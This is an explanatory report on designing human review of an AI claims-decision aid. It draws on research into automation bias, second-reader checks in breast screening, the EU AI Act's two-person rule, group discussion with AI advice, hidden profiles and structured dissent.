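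### When each reviewer relies on the other

The calculation so far assumes that people work as hard in a pair as they do alone. Psychologists call the tendency to put less effort into a shared task "social loafing". *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) looked for it among people who had to cross-check an automated process while doing other tasks.

Participants who worked with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pair's combined results were no better than one person's. But participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a study from the Technical University of Berlin, participants likewise checked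 less when they were only told that a crewmate was monitoring the same process.

If the claims office's reviewers loafed to the same degree, each would catch 60% of errors in a 12-minute review instead of 80%. An independent pair would then catch 84%. With $r$ at 0.5, the pair would catch 72%, which is less than the 80% one reviewer would catch working alone, despite twice the staff. Cymek's results suggest a simple precaution: recording each reviewer's decision separately and showing both reviewers the seeded errors they missed.

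A colleague's good record can also make people less careful. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone.

The 2023 paper tested whether people would do the same with a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 images but left out five in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.3.

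The two groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same area of it. The researchers suspect that students working with the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. If so, a log of which pages a claims reviewer opened can't rule out loafing. The evidence is limited, since only five defects could have shown a difference between the groups. Loafing is also hard to tell from automation bias here, because the students had just seen the robot get 240 images right.

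Adding a second person in a cockpit doesn't seem to protect against automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with individuals in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Crews were as prone as individuals to errors of omission and commission, and training about automation bias reduced only the errors of commission. Crew members normally share their displays and talk to each other, so this result is weak evidence about two people who check separately.

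Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, observers found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information with the second that could influence the check, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

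The nurses had understandable reasons for not checking independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, reports that staff lacked the time and people for independent checks, and that some saw no point in repeating them for a familiar dose. One nurse said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is like trusting an aid because it is usually right, and it means the second signature gives no protection when the dose is wrong.

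Double-checking medicines may sometimes reduce errors. An editorial by Pfeiffer (2020) describes a review of 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of those three found that double-checking reduced errors.

### Hiding the first reviewer's decision

A second review can be open, where the second reviewer sees what the first decided, or blind, where they don't. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together, which supports blind review, at least for simple half-hour tasks.

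The largest comparison comes from breast screening in England. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women, about a third of whom had a blind second reading. If the two readers disagreed, an arbitrator or a group decided.

Second readers copied some decisions. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader had asked for a recall, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of open readings, where the first decision was visible, and 69.8% of blind ones. When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, the second reader asked for a recall in about 2.3% of both open and blind readings. These readers seem to have been influenced by a colleague's request for a recall but not by a colleague's decision that nothing was suspicious. That counts against the idea that people who see an approval will simply repeat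 it.

Screening found about the same share of cancers with open reading (82.6%) as with blind reading (82.4%). But open reading led to more false alarms, because when a second reader copied a doubtful recall, the case never reached the arbitrator who might have cleared it. Of the women recalled, 20.6% had cancer with open reading and 22.1% with blind reading.

An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found a larger benefit from blind reading. It raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83%, but also raised the share of women recalled from 2.9% to 3.3%. The results may differ because the two countries settle disagreements differently. The Dutch programme had no arbitrator, and one reader's opinion was enough for a recall. A second reader who knew that a colleague had seen nothing may have hesitated to recall a woman on their own judgement, while an English reader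 could leave the decision to someone else.

Neither study assigned women to blind or open reading at random. In England, even the first readers recalled fewer women when the second reading was blind, although they had no second opinion to see. The centres that used blind reading may therefore have differed in other ways, such as having more experienced staff.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from a Scottish service where second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, and less often with those less experienced. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it had no data on cancers that screening missed.

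They suggest letting newly qualified readers learn from seeing the first opinion. A claims office could get much of that benefit by showing junior reviewers a colleague's decision after they have recorded their own. Hiding a colleague's decision adds no step to the review, unlike a staged reveal, but the second reviewer cannot go straight to the page that worried the first.

### Reviewing every claim twice or only the disputed ones

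In British breast screening, two readers assess every case and a third settles disagreements. According to de Vries and colleagues, a pair with an agreement score of 0.4 (where 1 is perfect agreement) sends 36 more cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair with a score of 0.8. An office that lets its second reviewers copy the first reviewer's decisions will therefore have fewer disputes to settle, and managers could mistake this for an improvement.

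Calling in a second reviewer only when the first disagrees with the aid, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, takes less reviewer time. This can reduce false overrides, but it can't raise the catch rate, because the second reviewer never sees the errors that the first accepts.

In the claims office, reviewers overrule 24 of the aid's recommendations a day, of which 11 are wrong and 13 are right. Suppose a second reviewer spends 12 minutes on each override and judges 80% of both kinds correctly. The second reviewer would uphold about nine of the 11 correct overrides and reverse about ten of the 13 mistaken ones. This would take 288 minutes a day and reduce the office's wrong decisions from 38 to roughly 30, which is worthwhile if all mistakes are equally bad. But it would also let through about two more of the aid's errors, so it suits an office whose reviewers overrule too readily, not one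 whose reviewers accept too many recommendations.

To catch more errors, the second reviewer has to see claims where the first reviewer accepted the automated recommendation. The office could choose these claims by their stakes, for example by giving a blind second review to every proposed refusal that might leave someone unable to pay rent.

In a Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI sent each examination to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

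The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was appreciably worse, and the safer conclusion is that it was not. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

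epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. It concludes that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading. This goes a little further than the trial, which kept two human readers for some examinations and didn't separate the benefit of choosing those examinations from the benefit of the AI's help in reading them.

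The trial therefore supports using AI to decide which cases need a second person more than it supports removing that person altogether. In a claims office, a system separate from the aid should make that decision, because choosing cases by the aid's own confidence would miss the mistakes for which that confidence was highest.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

European law will require a second person in one situation, remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national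 law. The rule is one of the Act's postponed high-risk duties, so it doesn't apply yet.

Because both people have to confirm the match, either can stop a false one. Either can also reject a correct one, but that trade-off makes sense when a false match could get an innocent person detained.

Whether the article requires independence depends on the word "separately". Two signatures on a single check would presumably not be enough, since each person has to verify the match. But the article doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. The Act's recital 73 says that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator. The most natural reading is that the Act requires two checks but allows one to influence the other. Someone could argue that a person who already knows a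 colleague's answer hasn't verified the match separately, and no court can have settled the point yet.

Even under a strict reading, the two judgements wouldn't be statistically independent. Both people look at the same pair of faces and know that the system matched them, so they can make the same mistake. If each verifier caught half of the false matches, an independent pair would catch 75%. With $r$ at 0.8, the pair would catch 55%, barely more than one person would, and the logs would still contain two separate verifications for every match. An organisation can lower $r$ somewhat by hiding each verifier's answer until both have recorded one, and it can test the pair by adding known false matches to their work.

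## Running a group discussion under a deadline

In the most direct experiment on whether discussion helps reviewers catch errors, groups followed wrong recommendations more often than individuals did. An office might expect the opposite, because three reviewers discussing a claim, unlike reviewers who check it separately, can tell each other about errors that some of them missed.

### Groups and individuals with the same aid

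Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked American online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age and earlier crimes, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. 93 people decided alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Group members discussed each defendant in a text chat and could move on only when they all chose the same answer. Everyone had already practised on similar cases and seen how often they and COMPAS were right.

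| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the aid when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in Chiang and colleagues' sample, so accepting bad advice more often mostly cancelled out the accuracy that groups gained by rejecting good advice less often.

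In the terms used for the claims office, individuals had a catch rate of 47% and a false override rate of 37%, a gap of 10 percentage points. Groups had rates of 32% and 24%, a gap of eight points. Discussion therefore made people more reluctant to overrule advice, whether right or wrong, without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart.

Simple vote-counting explains little of this. If three people each followed wrong advice 53% of the time, judged independently and took a majority vote, the group would follow it about 55% of the time:

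$$0.53^3 + 3 \times 0.53^2 \times 0.47 \approx 0.55$$

If they went with the aid unless all three rejected it, the figure would be $1 - 0.47^3$, or about 90%. The actual 68% lies in between, as it would if groups sometimes let the aid settle their disagreements. (The calculation is rough, because 43 of the 92 groups had only two members.)

In the chat logs, some groups used the recommendation to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," and a colleague who had leaned the other way gave in. Other groups started from the recommendation. One opened its discussion with "I agree with the machine prediction", and the members then discussed whether the prediction was reasonable instead of working out their own. Some people cited COMPAS to support what they already thought, or reposted its answer in case the others had forgotten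 it.

A confident objection could change a group's decision. In one chat, the first speaker said the case could go either way and mentioned that the machine predicted reoffending. A second disagreed because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed with the second speaker. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the aid's answer when members hold weak, differing opinions, and reject it when someone holds a strong one. Members of groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale).

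Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was under two points. An office concerned about unequal treatment might value this smaller gap even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

The design probably encouraged deference. A "risk analysis bot" stated the recommendation at the top of every chat, and groups had to be unanimous, which gave them a reason to want a tie-breaker. The task was also very hard, since people without the aid were right only 47.5% of the time in a pilot. Nobody had a deadline, although the software removed anyone who did nothing for two minutes. The experiment is good evidence that discussion can increase over-reliance, but it can't show what time pressure adds.

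In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by contrast, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that teams of four showed significantly less automation bias than students working alone. The 46 master's students in the study worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. The teams finished with 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, against 69% for the lone students.

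The different tasks may explain the conflicting results. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, but nobody can prove in a chat that a defendant won't reoffend. Natali and colleagues also had every student write down an answer before seeing the advice or talking to anyone, which Chiang and colleagues did not. Some insurance claims resemble the puzzles, such as those where a renewal notice settles whether a policy had lapsed. Others are closer to predicting reoffending because they depend on whether the claimant is telling the truth.

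### Why the decisive facts stay unspoken

A group can catch an error that no member would catch alone, but only if people say what they know. Since Stasser and Titus in 1985, psychologists have studied how often people do this using a task called a hidden profile. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. Each member's facts favour a wrong answer, but all the facts together favour the right one.

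Suppose three reviewers in the claims office divide up a long file on a water leak. All of them read the summary, which contains two facts in favour of refusing the claim: the claimant reported the leak five weeks late, and the photographs show old stains. The aid has only the summary, so it recommends refusal. Each reviewer then finds one fact in favour of paying. One finds a hospital letter that explains the delay, another a plumber's report that dates the burst pipe, and the third a survey which shows that the old stains came from a different leak. Counting every fact equally gives:

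| | Facts for refusing | Facts for paying | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid | 2 | 0 | Refuse |
| Any one reviewer | 2 | 1 | Refuse |
| All three reviewers together | 2 | 3 | Pay |

If the meeting starts with a show of hands, all three reviewers vote for refusal, which the aid also recommends. These four judgments rest on the same two facts, so they are not independent. Each reviewer has reached a reasonable conclusion from the evidence they had, and nobody has been careless or afraid to speak. The group will still refuse a valid claim unless all three mention what they found.

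Group members probably won't say much about facts that only one of them knows. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence? (2026)* summarises 65 studies in which groups talked much more about shared facts than about facts that one member had, and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong (2026)* describes the common-knowledge effect, in which a fact that someone mentions has more weight in the group's judgement if more members already knew it.

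Part of the imbalance is just arithmetic. Let $q$ be the chance that a reviewer mentions any given fact they know, and let $k$ be the number of reviewers who know it. If they decide independently what to say, the chance that the fact comes up is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

For the water leak, that gives:

| Chance that a reviewer mentions a fact they know | A fact all three know comes up | A fact only one knows comes up | All three private facts come up |
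|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 80% | 51% |
| 40% | 78% | 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 49% | 20% | 1% |

A deadline makes this worse. If a shorter meeting halves each person's chance of mentioning a fact they know, from 40% to 20%, the chance that a shared fact comes up falls by a little over a third, while the chance that a private fact comes up falls by half. The chance that all three private facts come up falls to an eighth of what it was. With very little time, a fact that three people know is almost three times as likely to come up as one that only one person knows.

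Time pressure may also strengthen the wish for closure, the desire for a definite answer. Accepting the answer most people already favour is the quickest way to satisfy it. A reviewer who thinks the case is nearly settled, with five minutes left and two more claims to discuss, has little reason to bring up a hospital letter that would reopen it. People in hidden-profile experiments also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, so a reviewer leaning towards refusal may never mention the letter.

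But groups also stop early when they have time to spare. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), teams had up to 30 minutes to choose a pilot for an airline, and their recorded discussions lasted about 19 minutes on average. Teams without an AI mentioned 58% of the shared facts and 39% of the unshared ones, although they had been told in advance that each member had some unique information. Only 28% of these teams chose the best of the four candidates, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. A longer meeting would therefore not be enough by itself.

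### What an AI member adds

Zercher and colleagues tested whether an AI could make up for this. They studied 215 students in 81 teams and gave some teams a chatbot called Alex, built on the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. They introduced Alex as part of the team.

In one condition, Alex had all the facts and recommended the best candidate. In another, it had only the facts that a third team member would have had, and it recommended a worse one. (Those teams had two people instead of three, so that the same facts were still spread over three members.)

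| Team | Number of teams | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 25 | 28% |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 28 | 68% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 28 | 29% |

The fully informed AI helped teams a lot, though a team that just followed its recommendation would have been right every time. The partly informed AI didn't help, even though teams that used it talked more and mentioned 58% of the unshared facts.

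Those teams needed to reject Alex's recommendation and still use its facts, which were all true. They accepted the recommendation in only 41% of cases, compared with 79% for teams with the fully informed AI. But all eight teams that chose the best candidate had at least one member who had preferred that candidate before the discussion. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that nobody else could confirm and fell back on their earlier preferences.

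Nobody had told the teams how much information Alex had. A claims office can avoid that problem by listing the documents the aid has processed. In the water-leak example, reviewers who knew that the aid had processed only the summary would realise that its agreement gave them no further evidence. That aid is even less useful than the partly informed Alex, which had some facts that the other team members lacked.

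The students studied their information for ten minutes and then worked from memory, and the chatbot was much weaker than current ones. Reviewers with an open file can check a surprising fact, which should make them more willing to use it. A stronger chatbot might explain its facts better, but it can't supply a document it wasn't given.

### Getting the facts out and then using them

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of getting group members to share what they know. In the experiment, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups got no help, and some saw a message asking them to encourage everyone to share all the relevant information they had. Others had a facilitator, either a person or a large language model, that was given none of the facts and was there to draw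 everyone out and keep track of the pros and cons.

Neither the reminder nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on how many facts came up. The language model increased the number by about three out of a possible 30. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups it facilitated, compared with 39% of groups without help.

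But the decisions were no better. The right-hand column below shows how often groups would have chosen the best city if they had added one point for each favourable fact they mentioned and subtracted one for each unfavourable fact.

| Help | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by counting the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
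| Language model | 23% | 63% |

The differences between the kinds of help weren't statistically significant, but the gap between the columns is large in every row. Many groups discussed enough facts to identify the best city and still chose the wrong one. Their decisions were also more closely related to facts about the city they had favoured at the start than to facts about the best one. Equal weights are only one way of scoring a city, and people could reasonably care more about transport than humidity. But such priorities can't easily explain why so many people preferred the city their own briefing had made look best.

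A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with one best candidate. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when people agreed too quickly, either in the group chat or in private messages to each member. The model wasn't given the right answer, and it intervened only when it judged that a message would help. All three members chose the best candidate in 33% of groups without the model (15 of 46), compared with 57% (26 of 46) whether the model used the group chat or private messages.

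Two features of the task probably contributed to that success. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had shared its facts only had to count them. They also counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous. Groups with the language model were much more likely to agree on a candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from winning over a last dissenter instead of finding a better answer. The private messages didn't significantly increase the number of private facts people shared about the best candidate, but they raised the success rate as much as the public ones did.

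The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of help works. Alsobay and colleagues used an older model, which sent a message every 90 seconds, and their groups were larger. But both results fit the idea that people need a clear way to add up the facts as well as a reason to mention them. The claims office could keep one visible list, with the facts for paying in one column and the facts for refusing in the other, and ask everyone to judge the claim from it.

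### Is this groupthink?

Janis used the term groupthink for bad decisions that come from a close group's wish to stay unanimous, though people often apply it to any bad group decision. His historical cases can make that explanation plausible but can't establish it. The American advisers who approved the Bay of Pigs invasion may have been too friendly to argue, but they may also have lacked information or trusted the wrong experts. Nobody can repeat the decision with a less friendly group to find out. People who describe such meetings afterwards also know how things ended, which makes any silence look like suppressed doubt.

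The newer experiments show that a group doesn't have to be close-knit to settle on an answer too early. Chiang and colleagues' participants were anonymous strangers who would never meet again, and Alsobay and colleagues' groups had spent one minute introducing themselves. Both made the sort of mistake people blame on groupthink. These results don't refute Janis, who was trying to explain certain political disasters rather than every poor committee decision, but a wrongly refused insurance claim can be explained without his theory.

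The best experimental evidence that belonging to a group matters is still Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, in which students made roughly twice as many errors when they competed as a team for a prize. So a friendly team may well face pressure to conform as well as the problem of unspoken facts. The claims office can check which problem it has if reviewers write down their views before each meeting. A reviewer who privately wrote "pay", heard no new facts and then said "refuse" gave way to the others or to the aid. If all three privately wrote "refuse" while each had a fact that pointed the other way, nobody hid a disagreement, and encouraging people to be braver wouldn't have helped.

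### A 20-minute meeting

The office might hold a meeting when a proposed refusal could do serious harm. Three reviewers would first read the file for 12 minutes each, or divide it if it is too long. The meeting could then run like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Each reviewer writes down a verdict, the facts behind it and their page numbers, without seeing the recommendation |
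| 0–6 minutes | Reviewers take turns reading out facts, starting with those that the others may have missed, and nobody gives a verdict |
| 6–10 minutes | The group puts the facts in one list and checks any that are in dispute |
| 10–12 minutes | Everyone gives a verdict, the most senior person last |
| 12–18 minutes | The group sees the recommendation and compares its reasons with the list |
| 18–20 minutes | Everyone votes, and someone records the reason |

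The meeting itself takes 60 minutes of staff time, as much as five careful reviews. Among the 180 most doubtful claims in the earlier example, 14% of recommendations were wrong, so five careful reviews at the assumed catch rate of 80% would catch about 0.56 errors. A meeting about one claim can catch one error at most. While doubtful claims are waiting for a first review, the office should save meetings for claims where a mistake would do much more harm than usual.

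The conformity experiments provide good support for private written judgements. Students who had signed a written answer yielded far less to a wrong majority. But those students didn't discuss anything, and writing down a verdict may also make people defend it. Of Zercher and colleagues' 25 teams without an AI, 23 chose a candidate whom at least one member had already preferred. The form should therefore have space for facts and page numbers as well as a verdict, so that reviewers have something to contribute besides a position.

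Reviewers should also write down their assessments before they see the recommendation. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition (2026)*, participants made larger errors when their group's first estimates leaned the same way, even after the researchers accounted for each person's initial error. They also gave more weight to what their peers thought. Reading the same recommendation first could easily make reviewers' estimates lean the same way, although the experiment didn't test that.

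Taking turns to read out facts probably works better than asking people to share them, given that the reminder in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment had so little effect. Starting with the less obvious facts matters most when the meeting might run out of time, because facts that everyone knows will probably come up anyway.

The evidence for letting the leader speak last is indirect, because most of the groups in these experiments had no leader. Second readers in the Scottish breast screening service agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, which suggests that a senior reviewer who speaks first could end the discussion. Having the leader speak last takes no extra time, so it is worth doing even on weak evidence. It won't help much if the senior reviewer has already made their opinion obvious while the others were reading out facts.

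The hardest choice is when to show the recommendation. Natali and colleagues compared two orders. All the students first wrote their own answers to a puzzle. Some teams then discussed it for a minute, gave a group answer, saw the chatbot's advice and had one more minute to decide. The other teams saw the advice before their discussion, which lasted two minutes.

| | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
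|---|---|---|
| Discussion first | 50% | 75% |
| Advice first | 58% | 79% |

Teams that saw the advice first finished four points higher than teams that discussed first, but they had also started eight points higher. The difference between the two orders is less than one puzzle per team, and the paper doesn't report a test of it. The paper also lists six teams, but its figures imply seven (three with advice first and four with discussion first). These scores aren't a good enough reason to choose either order for a workplace.

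The kinds of mistake are more informative. Teams that discussed first were less likely to give up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Natali and colleagues suggest that early discussion may have entrenched groupthink. A simpler explanation is that these teams had half as long to think about the advice. The comparison is also uncertain because the researchers used the group's own answer as the starting point for teams that discussed first, and an average of the private answers for the rest.

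There is also some evidence for involving an aid early. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI (2025)* describes studies by Gürkan and Yan in which a chatbot gave teams additional information about the task. The chatbot improved information sharing and decisions most when it did this early in the discussion. But the aid in a claims office supplies a verdict, not just information. The office could separate the two by showing reviewers any documents or warnings the aid has found while they read the file, and hiding its "pay" or "refuse" until they have given their own verdicts. Even then, a warning can sometimes reveal the aid's verdict.

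If the office holds back the recommendation, it needs to leave the group enough time to consider it. The timetable above allows six minutes, because a group that sees the recommendation in the last 60 seconds can do little except accept or ignore it.

Finally, the office should decide before the meeting how to resolve a split vote. Suppose each of the three reviewers would catch 80% of errors alone, and that they miss errors independently, which is optimistic. A majority vote would then catch about 90%. If the group goes with the aid whenever its members disagree, all three have to spot the error, and the catch rate falls to $0.8^3$, or about 51%, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. If a reviewer can't decide and the other two disagree, the claim should go to a senior assessor, or wait until the next day if nobody is free. The recommendation shouldn't take effect just because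 the 20 minutes are over.

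## Organising disagreement

Panel members can share every fact in the file and still agree too easily, because none of them has a reason to argue against the answer they all favour. Structured dissent assigns someone to do so. In experiments, real disagreement has fairly consistently made groups talk for longer and bring up more facts. There is less evidence that appointing someone to disagree has the same benefit.

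### Appointing someone to object

The best-known method is the devil's advocate, a member who argues against the group's favoured answer whatever they personally think. In the claims office it could work like this:

1. The panel provisionally agrees to refuse a claim.
2. The chair asks one member to argue for payment and gives them five minutes alone with the file.
3. That member presents the objections without interruption, with a page number for each.
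4. The panel answers each objection from the file or admits that it can't.
5. Everyone votes again.

Dialectical inquiry, as Macmillan's *Resist Groupthink* defines it, also requires the objector to propose a different solution. In the full version, two people or teams start from the same facts, develop opposing plans and state the assumptions behind each. The panel then decides which assumptions hold.

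If the only choices are paying and refusing, the two methods are nearly the same, since an argument against refusal is an argument for payment. They differ more when the question is how much to pay. A devil's advocate can attack a £2,000 settlement without proposing another figure, but someone who has to defend £3,000 will soon reveal what the dispute is about, such as whether the kitchen floor needs replacing, which the panel can check.

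*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* compares both methods with an "expert approach", in which managers base a strategy on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Their position is quite close to that of a panel that receives a recommendation. The paper also notes that earlier research on the two methods had conflicting results.

Later reviews were more favourable. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite reviews by Schwenk (1990) and Katzenstein (1996) as evidence that both methods improve group decisions. They add that something other than disagreement might explain the improvement, such as the structure these methods impose on a discussion. If so, a panel that spent the same time on a good checklist might do as well.

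Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry has a clear advantage over the other. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

### Whether the objector has to mean it

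The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment in which groups of four discussed how much compensation to award. Each participant learned that two of the others shared her preference for a low award. The remaining member either agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

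The researchers scripted all the other members' arguments and gave the sincere objector and the devil's advocate identical ones. Participants in those two conditions therefore differed only in what they believed about the objector. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissent, a devil's advocate mostly led people to find more support for what they already thought. In their own experiment, sincere dissent did better than three kinds of devil's advocate, measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. The group either knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's private view.

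Surprisingly, even an advocate known to believe the argument did worse than an ordinary dissenter. Perhaps people discount an objection once they know someone was told to raise it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Business Standard's *Book Extract* offers another reason, that a devil's advocate has little to gain from a vigorous challenge.

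Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) reported a similar result in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They divided 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured.

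These findings do not show that an appointed objector is worse than none. Nemeth and the 2002 experiment compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, while the favourable reviews mostly compared assigned dissent with ordinary procedures. Assigned dissent could therefore be less effective than sincere dissent but still better than ordinary procedures. The researchers also measured different outcomes, and a more balanced search for information does not always lead to a better decision.

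The 2006 experiment did measure decisions. Groups of three chose one of four job candidates, and each member's information favoured a weaker candidate over the best one. The researchers varied whether the members agreed before they met.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best one | 46 | 26% |
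| They disagreed, and one member preferred the best one | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information, against 54% for groups that agreed. One unanimous group mentioned no information. Its members just compared preferences and chose the candidate they all preferred.

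This reverses the result of the 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus that introduced hidden profiles, in which groups whose members were split between two wrong answers did no better than groups that agreed (12% right against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment relied on members' reactions to the information they received to create the split, and that this worked poorly.

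A claims panel can't fully benefit from its members being wrong in different ways. If the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", anyone who disagrees with a wrong majority has the right answer, so the 62% row is the closer comparison. The 26% row is more relevant to the size of a settlement, where three people can give three different wrong figures.

Groups that disagreed also took longer, talking for about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 15 for groups that agreed. The experimenters set no strict time limit. A panel with only 20 minutes would have to stop before the average disagreeing group finished, so it might get only part of the benefit.

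An office can't order its reviewers to disagree sincerely, but it can use the disagreement that already exists. If reviewers record their verdicts before a meeting, the chair can invite people whose verdicts differ. Business Standard likewise recommends forming groups of people who already sincerely favour different solutions before they deliberate. An appointed objector is then mainly useful when the stakes are high and everyone agrees, as in the water-leak example.

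### Assuming that the decision has failed

A premortem is a way to have everyone object to a plan at once. The psychologist Gary Klein designed it for project teams, and Collins summarises his procedure in *The premortem*. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

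Before a claims panel refuses a claim, its chair might say, "It's next March, and an ombudsman has told us to pay this claim. What did we miss?" Nobody has to oppose a colleague, because the chair has asked everyone to assume that the refusal was wrong. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent team member pointed out that a military planning program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

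The study most often cited as evidence for the premortem, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

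Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Once people had proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that the technique reduced confidence among 53 students judging a plan to deal with a security breach.

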